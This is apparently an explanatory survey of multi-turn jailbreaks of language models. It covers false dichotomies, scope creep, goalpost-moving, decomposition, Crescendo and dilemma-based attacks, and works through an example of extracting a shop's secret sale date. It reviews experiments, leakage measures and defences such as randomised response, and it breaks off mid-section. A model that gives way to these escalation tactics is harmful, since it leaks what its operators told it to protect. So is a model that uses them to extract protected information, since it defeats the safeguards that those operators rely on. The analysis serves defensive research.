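# Multi-turn manipulation of language models: false dichotomies, scope creep and goalpost-moving

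## What multi-turn manipulation is

Multi-turn manipulation means getting a language model to produce, over several messages, something it would refuse if asked for in a single message. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Three forms look much like ordinary conversation: forcing a choice between two answers (a false dichotomy), expanding a permitted task little by little (scope creep), and redefining a rule after a refusal (goalpost-moving). All three are kinds of jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that makes a model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse.

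The best-known safety tests use single messages. HarmBench, a widely used test suite, covers 510 harmful behaviours and gives the model one message for each, as Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco point out in *Proprietary Problems*. A model can do well on such a test and still comply with harmful requests in a longer conversation.

### How a chat model takes in a conversation

A language model continues the text it receives. Each time a user sends a message, the application sends the model the system instructions, the conversation history (every earlier message and reply, in order) and the new message. The model generates its reply from all of this text. Some products shorten very long histories or add notes from past chats.

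This arrangement helps an attacker. The user writes much of the input and can start setting up a request several turns before making it. The model's replies also become input, so a concession at turn 3 is part of the input at turn 4. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that depends on this. The attacker asks for related content step by step until the model has produced enough of it to override its safety training. Russinovich and Salem (2025) stress that the messages are benign and readable, without the strange strings of characters that some other jailbreaks need.

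System instructions, also called a system prompt, are text that the business deploying the model places before the first user message. They usually set the assistant's role and the subjects it may handle. Developers train models to give these instructions priority over what users write, but the model receives both as text in the same input. Only this training enforces the instructions unless the business builds a separate check.

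Refusals come from training too. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. Often, people then compare pairs of replies, and further training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods as supervised fine-tuning for the examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization for the comparisons. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but it is less reliable than code that blocks a request. Replies also contain some randomness, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. Much refusal training uses short, single-turn conversations, as Li, Han and colleagues noted when they released a collection of human-written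 jailbreaks with *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*.

### The attack as a loop

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), reviewed 45 methods of multi-turn jailbreaking and described one procedure that covers them all. They count a method as multi-turn only if it uses at least two attacker messages with their replies, or several conversations coordinated towards one goal. A single message containing an invented dialogue does not qualify.

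The loop has an attacker A with an objective T, a target model V (for "victim"), and a judge J, a person or another model that scores how far the output fulfils T. For a single conversation it runs like this:

1. The history starts as H₀, which holds the system instructions if there are any.
2. At turn t the attacker reads the history so far, settles on a strategy σₜ and writes a message qₜ.
3. The target model produces a reply rₜ. The reply is partly random, and its probabilities depend on the new message and on the whole history: rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁).
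4. The pair (qₜ, rₜ) joins the history, which becomes Hₜ.
5. The judge gives the output a score sₜ. If sₜ reaches a threshold τ, the attack has succeeded. If not, the loop goes back to step 2, until the attacker has used up the turn budget N.

An attack succeeds if sₜ ≥ τ for some t ≤ N. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

The target's reply in step 3 depends on the history, so earlier turns can affect later replies. If the reply depended on qₜ alone, an attacker with ten turns would simply have ten separate attempts. A success rate means little without its N and τ, because for a given attacker, a larger budget N or a lower threshold τ can add successes but never remove any.

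The judge is separate from any monitor that a deployed system runs. It needs T as an input because it scores the output against T, whereas a monitor has to work without T.

In their survey, Li and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker organises the harmful intent. In dialogue escalation, the attacker does this through the wording of successive messages. Other categories cover attackers who plan or revise a strategy, explore several branches of a conversation at once, or split the objective across unconnected sessions. False dichotomies, scope creep and goalpost-moving belong mainly to dialogue escalation, because each uses earlier turns to change how a later request reads. An attacker who switches between them after each refusal is also revising a strategy, and a method can carry both labels. The survey's experiments suggest that the arrangement of the turns matters more than their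 number.

### One secret and three ways to get at it

A harmless secret can illustrate the patterns. Suppose a shop plans an unannounced one-day sale next month and has put the date in the system instructions of its website assistant, with an order not to disclose it. (A more careful shop would leave the date out. Conley and Chang note that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks system prompt leaks among the most critical risks for applications of this kind.) The month has 31 days, so a customer who guesses at random has about a 3% chance of being right.

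The order also covers hints, because a reply that rules out some of the 31 days reveals part of the secret. In the loop, T is the date. A strict judge gives 1 to a reply that reveals the exact day and 0 to everything else. A finer judge could score (31 − m)/30, where m is the number of days still possible after the reply, so that the score rises from 0 to 1 as the customer narrows down the date.

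Giarrusso and colleagues used nearly the same set-up in a contest with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. One of the nine tasks was to make a small model reveal a word despite system instructions to keep it hidden.

A false dichotomy is a request that offers only two answers, both of which reveal information, and leaves out the option of choosing neither. For example, the customer asks for a one-word reply on whether the sale falls in the first or second half of the month. A truthful answer narrows the date to 15 or 16 possible days. The strict judge would count this as a failed attack, but the finer one, with τ set at 0.5, would count it as a success. Declining to discuss future sales would leave all 31 days possible.

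In scope creep, a permitted task gradually expands to include something the shop never permitted. The customer asks for help planning the month's shopping, which is what the assistant is for. Over the next turns, the customer adds a budget, then a column for the best day to buy each item. The assistant would have to use the sale date to fill in that column well, even though the customer never asks when the sale is.

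Goalpost-moving means redefining an earlier rule or refusal so that it no longer seems to cover the current request. This time, the assistant has already declined to give the date. The customer repeats the same request but now claims that the rule covers only public announcements, and that telling a regular customer privately isn't one.

A false dichotomy restricts the answers, scope creep changes the request, and goalpost-moving changes the rule. Someone reading a transcript can often spot a false dichotomy in a single message. To spot scope creep, they have to compare the latest request with the first one, and to spot goalpost-moving, they have to compare the customer's version of the rule with what the shop wrote.

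Decomposition is closely related to scope creep, but the requests don't have to expand. It splits a forbidden goal into requests that each look harmless. A customer might ask separately about blocked delivery slots, extra staff and the last day of the current prices, in any order, and work out the date from the answers. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), an early study of decomposition, reports that the answers were markedly less harmful when the researchers put all the sub-questions into one message. Spreading the questions over several turns was therefore partly responsible for the harmful answers.

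People have long used all of these tactics on each other. In logic, a false dilemma is an argument that treats two options as the only ones when others exist. In the foot-in-the-door technique, known from research on persuasion, agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. Goalpost-moving is closest to the low-ball technique, in which a seller secures agreement and then changes the terms, although in goalpost-moving the change comes after a refusal.

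### What other taxonomies call them

Published taxonomies divide the field differently. Conley and Chang tested 15 proprietary models with five families of multi-turn strategy. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists them as Crescendo-style escalation, refusal reframing, contextual ambiguity, role-play (including adopted personas), and breaking information into pieces that are later put back together. Giarrusso and colleagues group many techniques into seven broad families, and some of those techniques fit into a single message. The matches below are approximate because neither team set out to describe these three patterns.

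| Pattern | Conley and Chang | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False dichotomy | No category of its own; contextual ambiguity is the nearest | No category of its own; False Fact/Bias Instillation is the nearest |
| Scope creep | Crescendo-style escalation | Incremental Poisoning |
| Goalpost-moving | Refusal reframing | Context Ignoring, Sudo/Admin Mode, Repeated Request |

Goalpost-moving fits least well. In refusal reframing, according to a summary on longform.social, the attacker responds to a refusal with a new account of who they are or why they are asking. Strictly, this changes the facts and not the rule applied to them, but it serves the same purpose of making the earlier refusal look like a misunderstanding. The three techniques in the right-hand column are blunter. In Context Ignoring, the attacker tells the model to disregard its previous instructions. In Sudo/Admin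 Mode, the attacker claims that the model is running in a privileged mode without those instructions, and in Repeated Request, that it has already granted the same request.

Neither taxonomy has a category for the false dichotomy. A third, *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), comes a little closer. This test set of 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English includes a category called Fallacy Attack, which covers pseudo-logical arguments built on false premises. "There are only two possible answers" is one such premise, but the category includes many others. A developer could therefore publish low attack success rates for every category in all three taxonomies without having measured how the model handles a false dichotomy.

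Real conversations mix the patterns. The customer may begin with the shopping plan, be refused when the plan reaches the sale, argue that the rule covers only announcements, and then offer a choice between two weeks. Most of the 1,364 conversations from the Sapienza contest have more than one label. Even experts applying written definitions do not always agree. The two reviewers in Li and colleagues' survey, who could give a method several labels, initially agreed on 40 of the 45 methods. It makes more sense to label single moves than whole conversations.

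A success also isn't always due to the technique that preceded it. In the Sapienza contest, 7 of the 110 conversations that used no technique succeeded (6.4%), because the model simply did what the student asked. The family of techniques that includes Incremental Poisoning succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations (17.2%). The target model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even at the time, so these rates are weak evidence about larger systems. The baseline is still useful because without it a tester would credit the manipulation with every success.

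### Where honest use ends

People often offer two options, extend tasks and revise rules, usually for good reasons. A customer might ask whether to choose delivery or collection. Someone who wanted a recipe for two might now have eight guests coming and need a shopping list as well. If a shop's AI assistant wrongly refuses to give the shop's opening hours because of a rule about sales, the customer can fairly object that the rule doesn't cover opening hours. An assistant that treats such messages as attacks will refuse legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal, and the shop will probably switch it off.

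The form of a message doesn't show whether it is manipulative. A two-option question is fine if the assistant may give either answer and remains free to give neither. An expanded task is fine if the assistant could have done all of it for a user who asked outright at the start. Whether a revised rule is legitimate depends on who revises it. The shop can lift its ban on disclosing the date, but a customer cannot, however reasonable the argument sounds.

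The right reply depends less on the user's motive than one might expect. A customer who asks whether a sale will fall in the first or second half of the month may only want to know whether to wait for payday. The assistant should still answer as it would answer an attacker, by saying that it cannot discuss future sales and explaining what it can do about today's prices.

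## Why a model that refuses once may comply later

Suppose the shop's assistant declines to give the sale date at turn 1 and gives it at turn 8. A conversation doesn't retrain the model, so the change must come from the longer input, from chance over repeated tries, or both. If it comes mainly from turns that build on each other, the shop needs a check that covers whole conversations. If customers succeed mainly because they can keep trying, the shop needs to limit tries, including those in new conversations.

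Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, one of which is that earlier turns may change how the model interprets the last one. For example, a question about the best day to buy a coffee machine looks like ordinary planning after six turns about a shopping list, but it looks like an attempt to uncover secret promotions if the user has already asked about them twice.

The model may also stay consistent with its own earlier replies. A language model continues text, so an assistant that has helped five times in a conversation tends to help a sixth time. If this is right, an earlier refusal should make further refusals more likely.

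A model may follow an instruction less reliably as text accumulates after it. The shop's instruction is at the top of the input, and by turn 8 thousands of words may separate it from the newest message. If distance alone caused the problem, the content of those words wouldn't matter.

Finally, a model may comply later just because the attacker has tried more times. If a request succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A request that the model grants one time in twenty will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, even without manipulation. Trying again in a fresh conversation is called resampling.

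### Repeating a request and building up to it

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, putting 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways. In the direct condition, the attacker asked once. In the repetition condition, the attacker rephrased the request after each refusal, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the escalation condition, the attacker began with safe, related topics and moved towards the request within the same ten-turn limit. GPT-4o judged the replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4.

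| Target model | Direct request | Rephrased repetition | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request within one conversation added between 2 and 6 percentage points. With 100 requests per condition, a difference of that size on one model could be chance. Escalation, or building up to the request, added between 39 and 62 points, which is too large a difference to be chance. All four models came out in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a current system, but the comparison between conditions is still informative.

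But unlike repetition, escalation fills the history with related material and helpful replies, and it keeps early refusals out. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model complies because it reads the last message differently or because it is staying consistent with its earlier replies.

In a second comparison, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and varied the order of the questions leading up to the harmful one. They took these from a collection that labels each question by how malicious it is. One sequence grew steadily more malicious, another reused mild questions, and a third mixed the levels at random. The final targets were 50 harmful questions.

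| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

These are mostly small open models from 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues conclude that the order of the prompts matters beyond the amount of context. It clearly does on Llama-3, where the rising order succeeded on 41 of the 50 questions and repeating mild prompts succeeded on 23. On both Vicuna models, however, the two methods worked equally well, and they differed by only two questions on Qwen2, four on ChatGLM and five on Mistral. Accumulated context therefore explains much of the effect on these weaker models, and perhaps nearly all of it on some.

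"Accumulated context" is ambiguous here. The repeated mild questions added text to the conversation, but they also gave the model a run of questions it was willing to answer. A high success rate could mean that the system's rules had lost influence, or that the model was continuing a pattern of helpfulness. Neither comparison includes a control with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, which would help to separate these explanations.

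The number of turns alone doesn't seem to be the cause, at least on the Vicuna models, where success fell from nearly 100% to about a quarter when the same number of turns came in random order. Perhaps a random order sometimes puts a blunt question early, the model refuses it, and that refusal makes later refusals more likely. The success rates alone can't confirm this.

In one of three further experiments in the same survey, every sequence had the same number of steps and ended at the same level of malice, and only the spacing of the steps differed. Depending on the spacing, final success ranged from 10% to 100% on Qwen2 and from 20% to 96% on Llama-3. Success would not vary this much if attackers gained only from having more turns.

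Li and colleagues compared an attacker that followed one prepared plan with an attacker model that revised its plan after reading the replies, giving both seven turns and the same number of retries. The success rate was higher for the attacker that revised its plan, rising from 77% to 98% on DeepSeek-V3, from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o, from 47% to 70% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 27% to 47% on the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash. That attacker also had a pool of plans to choose from, so revising the plan may not account for all of the increase.

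In the remaining experiment, the number of tries played a modest role. An attack called ActorAttack approaches the same goal from several angles, each with its own prepared chain of reasoning. Adding angles raised success with diminishing returns, which is the pattern extra tries would produce. Removing the chain of reasoning had a considerably larger effect, and it reduced success.

### How far more tries can go

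A sceptic could reasonably argue that a multi-turn attack is roughly equivalent to resampling a single-turn attack the same number of times. An attacker in a conversation gets a reply at every turn, learns which wording failed, and in many automated attacks can go back and try a different message, so it is unfair to compare a multi-turn attack with a single message sent once.

Some published figures fit this view well. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, against 35% for a single turn, and attributes the improvement to gradual steering and feedback. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so the whole gain could come from the number of tries. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which tested one AI agent attacking another, found similar peak success during training for single-turn and multi-turn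 attackers (73.1% and 77.4%). *MT-JailBench* (2026) shows that several multi-turn methods also lose much of their success when a tester caps retries and restarts.

This arithmetic is weak because it treats all requests as equally likely to succeed. Suppose a model always refuses half of the requests in a test and grants each of the others 70% of the time. The average for one try is still 35%, but five tries bring it to only about 50%, because more tries don't help with the half it always refuses. A single-turn rate of 35% is therefore compatible with either 88% or 50% after five tries, so the 86% in *AutoAdv* could be mostly luck or mostly manipulation.

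Data from repeated attempts suggest that some harmful requests are much more likely to succeed than others. In *Jigsaw Puzzles*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) sent 189 plainly harmful questions to five models, five times each, as single messages. GPT-4o answered 3.6% of the attempts and answered 5.3% of the questions at least once. If all questions had been equally likely to succeed, it would have answered nearly 17% of them at least once. Llama-3.1-70B answered 12.6% of the attempts and 27.2% of the questions, compared with the 49% of questions expected if all had been equally likely to succeed. Resampling therefore more than doubled the success rate on Llama but raised it only slightly on GPT-4o.

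However, a determined attacker would resample their best single message instead of the plain question, and that might be far more effective. The strong form of the sceptical view therefore depends on whether a single message can work as well as a conversation.

### The same conversation in one message

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 537 successful human-written jailbreaks that Li, Han and colleagues had released. A script combined all the user's messages from each conversation, without the model's replies, into one prompt in one of three formats. The researchers sent these prompts to four models from 2024 and compared the results with the original conversations. They counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

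| Target model | Original conversation | Single message, range over three formats | Best of the three formats for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

The last column favors the single-message attacker, who gets three tries instead of one, so the range in the middle is the fairer comparison. By that measure, most of these attacks did not need the back-and-forth. Putting the conversation into one message worked better on Mistral and with two of the three formats on GPT-4o, about as well on GPT-4o mini, and somewhat worse on Llama.

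The result is weaker under a stricter standard. When Ha and colleagues counted only replies with the maximum harmfulness score, the original conversations succeeded 31.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 22.9% for the best single-message format. On Llama the figures were 16.0% and 11.2%. On GPT-4o, whether the conversations or the single messages did better depended on the format. A single message often drew a harmful reply, but less often a complete answer.

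The messages also came from conversations in which people adjusted what they wrote to a model's replies, and the collection contains only the attempts that worked. Ha and colleagues show that once someone has found the right words, they can often deliver them in a single message, but not that an attacker could have found those words without a conversation. The comparison also removes the human attacker's main advantage, because recorded messages can't be adjusted to a new reply.

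Distracting the model with irrelevant instructions became more effective when the conversation was converted to a single prompt, but telling it to carry on from its refusal seemed to require the real conversation. That makes sense for goalpost-moving, because the customer can't reinterpret a refusal that the shop's assistant hasn't given yet.

Yang and colleagues found a case that suggests the opposite. Their attack, a form of decomposition, splits a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments and has the model answer the reassembled question. They compared three ways of delivering it: all the fragments in one message, a dialogue pasted into one message (with replies typical of the real runs), and a real multi-turn conversation. The table gives the success rate per attempt.

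| Target model | Fragments in one message | Dialogue pasted into one message | Real turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.9% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 17.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 89.1% | 86.6% |

The form of delivery made little difference on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o mini resisted the bare fragments much better but complied once the message included the intermediate replies, whether or not the turns were real. On GPT-4o, nearly the same text succeeded 17.6% of the time in one message and 66.8% as a conversation. Yang and colleagues suggest that presenting all the fragments together tends to trigger the model's safeguards.

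Extra attempts can't explain the GPT-4o result, since these are rates per attempt. Five fresh tries of the pasted dialogue would succeed at most about 62% of the time, and an attacker would need at least six to match a single real conversation. Differences between questions could only lower that success rate and raise the number of tries needed. A conversation does take several messages, so the gap would be smaller if measured per message. The attack also relies more on hiding words than on persuasion, so it is better evidence about decomposition than about scope creep.

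### Whether the model's own replies matter

The text of the earlier replies matters on GPT-4o mini, and it may also matter that the model wrote them. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by examining the internals of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one ordinary and one with additional training, called circuit breakers, that interrupts harmful output. That training had cut the average success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8% in earlier tests, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded. The Crescendo attacker could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times, so part of that gap may again come from the number of tries.

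The internal measurements avoid this problem because they keep the reply fixed. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a reply it was processing was harmful. On single-turn examples, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and fed it back to the model with more or fewer of the preceding turns. With more turns, the classifier marked fewer of the reply's words as harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier turn.

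This is the best evidence that earlier turns change how a model processes what comes later, because the text being classified was identical each time and only the history differed. But it comes from only five successful conversations and a small model, and the shift in internal activity may not have caused the model to comply.

When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the classifier gave nearly identical results and the attack generally still worked. For these two models, then, labeling the earlier replies as the model's own turns made almost no difference. That counts against the idea that a model, like a person, feels bound by what it said earlier. A model may instead be continuing whatever pattern the input contains, whoever wrote it. The GPT-4o result in *Jigsaw Puzzles* shows that this doesn't hold for every model.

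### What a refusal leaves in the history

In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested this on nine production models in August 2026, using 60 questions that each asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution. In one condition, the question opened a fresh conversation. In another, the model had just refused a larger version that demanded a full ranking and an insult to anyone who disagreed. The final question was worded identically in both.

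A previous refusal can make a model either more or less likely to comply. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time in a fresh conversation and 65.8% after refusing the larger request. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also answered more often after refusing. The rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 29.8% to 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It changed little for the other two models. A model's size or general ability doesn't predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

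Jordan's controls count against another explanation, that any additional text weakens refusals. Asking one harmless factual question first reduced compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points overall. However, one short exchange is far too little to test whether instructions fade over thousands of words. On every model, compliance was lower after the model refused a large unrelated request than after it refused a large related one, so what the model refuses matters as well as the fact that it refused.

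This is not a jailbreak, because the models were asked only for opinions. When Jordan repeated the experiment on six models with requests that they sometimes refused in public safety tests, none became significantly more likely to comply, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to. Many of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code.

Other work that Jordan reviews suggests that refusals tend to persist. In one set of multilingual tests by Singhania and colleagues, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Some of that gap must come from the requests themselves, since a model is more likely to refuse the worst ones at the start. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting invented refusals into the input, which made attacks succeed less often.

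Agreement can also carry over to later replies. Meincke and colleagues (2026), again in Jordan's account, ran 126,000 conversations to test whether seven classic persuasion techniques worked on language models. Compliance with objectionable requests rose from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. The strongest technique was commitment, which begins by getting the model to agree to something smaller. This result fits the idea that a model continues the pattern of its earlier replies, and the commitment technique resembles the start of scope creep more closely than anything in the door-in-the-face experiment.

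### Do the results conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing two different kinds of repetition. In their repetition condition, Li and colleagues asked again in the same conversation, with every earlier refusal still in the input. Resampling means asking again with an empty history. Since refusals often make further refusals more likely, ten repetitions in one conversation may be much less likely to get the model to comply than ten separate conversations. The small gain from repetition therefore doesn't refute the claim that multi-turn attacks are roughly equal to resampling.

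Ha and colleagues show that many conversations still work when folded into one prompt, but this doesn't prove that claim either, because the prompt still contains the whole sequence of requests. If a prepared sequence works better than a plain request, whether sent as a conversation or as a single prompt, then the arrangement of the requests contributes to its success and waiting for replies is unnecessary. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that order matters.

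The evidence counts against the simplest version of the resampling view, in which an attacker only has to repeat the plain request. On GPT-4o, five fresh tries of the plain question barely helped. A stronger version, in which the attacker resamples a well-written single message, remains plausible for some models. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built *MultiBreak*, a test set of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, report that for some categories of harm, models look safe in single-turn tests but are much more vulnerable in conversation. Extra tries alone could produce that pattern where the single-turn success rate is low, but not where it is close to zero.

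An experiment to settle the matter would give every attacker the same number of replies from the target model, including replies that the attacker later discards. It would use the same goals, judge and success threshold for five conditions:

1. The plain request, each time in a fresh conversation.
2. The best available single-message attack, each time in a fresh conversation.
3. The plain request, rephrased after each refusal in one conversation.
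4. A gradual escalation, with no going back.
5. The final request from that escalation, after an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

Comparing the second and fourth conditions would decide the main dispute. The researchers would need to plot success against the number of replies used, because a single figure at ten replies could hide the point at which one method overtakes the other. If resampling the single message worked as well as escalating, the conversation would add only more attempts. Comparing the first and third conditions would show how much a refusal in the history reduces the attacker's success. The fifth would show whether length alone weakens the effect of instructions, which none of the experiments above tests properly.

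Another variation could keep the text of the escalation the same but attribute the earlier answers to someone else. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) does this with moral dilemmas, planting an answer and attributing it to the model itself, the user or another AI. Adding a harmful request as the last step would test whether a model is more likely to comply when the earlier concessions are presented as its own.

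The experiment would have to cover several models and report each one separately. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo came from the same company about a month apart, yet in Yang and colleagues' test, real turns raised the success rate sixfold on one and barely changed it on the other.

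## Forced choices between two options

A customer can use narrow questions, such as whether the sale falls in the first or second half of the month, to learn the sale date from an assistant that never agrees to disclose it. Each answer rules out some dates, and a few answers leave only one. A false dichotomy can also be a dilemma, in which the customer presents disclosure as the lesser of two evils and presses the assistant to choose. A defence against one method may do little against the other, because narrow questions exploit the information in the answers and dilemmas exploit the model's readiness to reason about right and wrong.

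### Learning a secret from narrow questions

Information theory measures information in bits. A truthful yes-or-no answer provides one bit when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Identifying one date out of 31 takes log₂(31), or about 4.95 bits, so five yes-or-no answers are enough and four usually aren't. The customer asks whether the sale falls after the 16th, then halves the remaining dates with each further question. Guessing single dates takes about 16 questions on average. "Is it the 14th?" provides only about 0.2 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no.

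Refusing doesn't protect a secret if the refusals depend on the truth. If the assistant says "no" to every wrong guess and "I can't discuss that" to the right one, the refusal confirms the guess. Similarly, five questions that each halve the possible dates still reveal the day of the month if the assistant denies what is false and declines to comment on what is true.

Random refusals only slow the customer down. An assistant that declines nine questions in ten, regardless of the true answer, and answers the rest truthfully reveals about 0.1 bits per question, so the customer needs about 50 questions.

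Unreliable answers also reveal information, unless they are right exactly half the time. If the assistant's answers are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, each one carries 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains after an answer with error rate p. Dividing the 4.95 bits by this amount gives 17.8, so the customer needs at least 18 answers to be almost certain of the date. A simple method takes more. A customer who asked each of five questions nine times and went with the majority would send 45 messages and get the date right about 91% of the time.

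Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this arithmetic into a general rule: the minimum number of queries is the information the attacker needs divided by the information that leaks per query. For K equally likely secrets, a tolerated error rate ε and a leak of I bits per query, their bound is

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I.

With 31 dates, a 5% error rate and 0.28 bits per answer, N is at least 14. This is lower than 18 partly because the customer accepts some risk of error and partly because the formula is a looser approximation.

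They also tested the rule on seven models, with attacks that tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful replies or recover text that the model had been made to forget. When attackers adapted each message to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed fell in proportion to the leak, as the rule predicts. Attackers who only rephrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the replies, but a few dozen when they also saw the model's written reasoning. The shop should therefore hide its assistant's reasoning from customers, because it may mention the date while explaining why the assistant can't disclose it.

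### Measuring and limiting the leak

The strict judge from the earlier example, which counts only the exact date, would miss most of this. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to learn something forbidden from whatever the model says, and can succeed to varying degrees without any single reply breaking a rule.

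Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before the conversation (p₀) and after it (p₁):

leakage = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much more likely the correct answer now seems to the attacker. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly sure. Without that weight, moving from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as moving from 10% to 90%.

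The table applies this measure to the sale date, using base-2 logarithms and the slowest route to the answer. The last column shows scores from the finer judge described earlier, which measures the share of wrong dates the customer has ruled out.

| Truthful answers | Dates left | Bits learned | Leakage, weighted by p₁ | Finer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.95 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
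| 3 | 4 | 2.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.95 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 1.00 |

The finer judge counts the first answer as half of the damage, while the weighted measure assigns most of the damage to the last two answers. A tester has to decide what the shop stands to lose before choosing a measure and a threshold. The first answer does most of the harm if customers will postpone purchases once they know the sale is in the second half of the month, but the last answers matter more if a competitor needs the exact day to undercut the sale.

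In Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, an attacker model that asked harmless-looking sub-questions (decomposition) gained more forbidden knowledge than one using an automated jailbreak, and set off a safety filter less often. They propose a defence called information censorship, which caps the expected leakage over a given number of queries, even for the best-placed attacker asking the most revealing questions.

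Randomised response can enforce such a cap. The system returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message. To keep the leakage from one reply within a limit L, it sets t to L divided by the most that any single reply could leak. If the assistant would otherwise answer truthfully, a direct question about the sale could leak all 4.95 bits. With a limit of 0.5 bits, the system would therefore return the real reply to roughly one such question in ten.

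A limit of 0.5 bits per question is still too generous over a whole conversation, because ten questions could leak 5 bits, which is more than the whole secret. To keep the total for ten questions at 0.5 bits, the assistant could answer only about one in a hundred. It also can't rely on counting a customer's earlier questions, because the customer can start new conversations.

If an empty reply has no value to an honest user, randomised response reduces the average value of the affected replies to t times what it was. Glukhov and colleagues also prove more generally that any system that caps leakage must restrict what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden one. For example, the sale date largely determines whether a fridge will be cheaper next week, so no reply can fully answer a customer who asks about next week's price and still protect the date.

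This drawback is small for the shop, because it has no reason to answer any question about future sales. It can set t to zero for that subject without changing anything else. The drawback is much greater for subjects such as chemistry, where the same fact may help both a student and an attacker. The cap is also hard to calculate there, because the developer would need to know what attackers already believe and which questions would teach them most.

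### Presenting disclosure as the lesser evil

A user who poses a dilemma tries to get the whole answer at once. Suppose the customer describes a neighbour whose fridge has broken and who can afford a new one only during a sale. The customer says the assistant must either share one sale date or leave the neighbour without a fridge for weeks. If the assistant says that sharing the date is the lesser evil, the customer will next ask it to act on that judgement.

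Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, automated this approach under the name TRIAL. A helper model turns a harmful request into a story in which a character must choose between the harmful act, presented as morally necessary, and refraining, which would have disastrous consequences. If the target model chooses to refrain, the attacker brings up those consequences again. Once the model endorses the harmful act, the attacker asks for more and more practical detail, as if it followed from a position the model had already taken. The attack takes at most six rounds.

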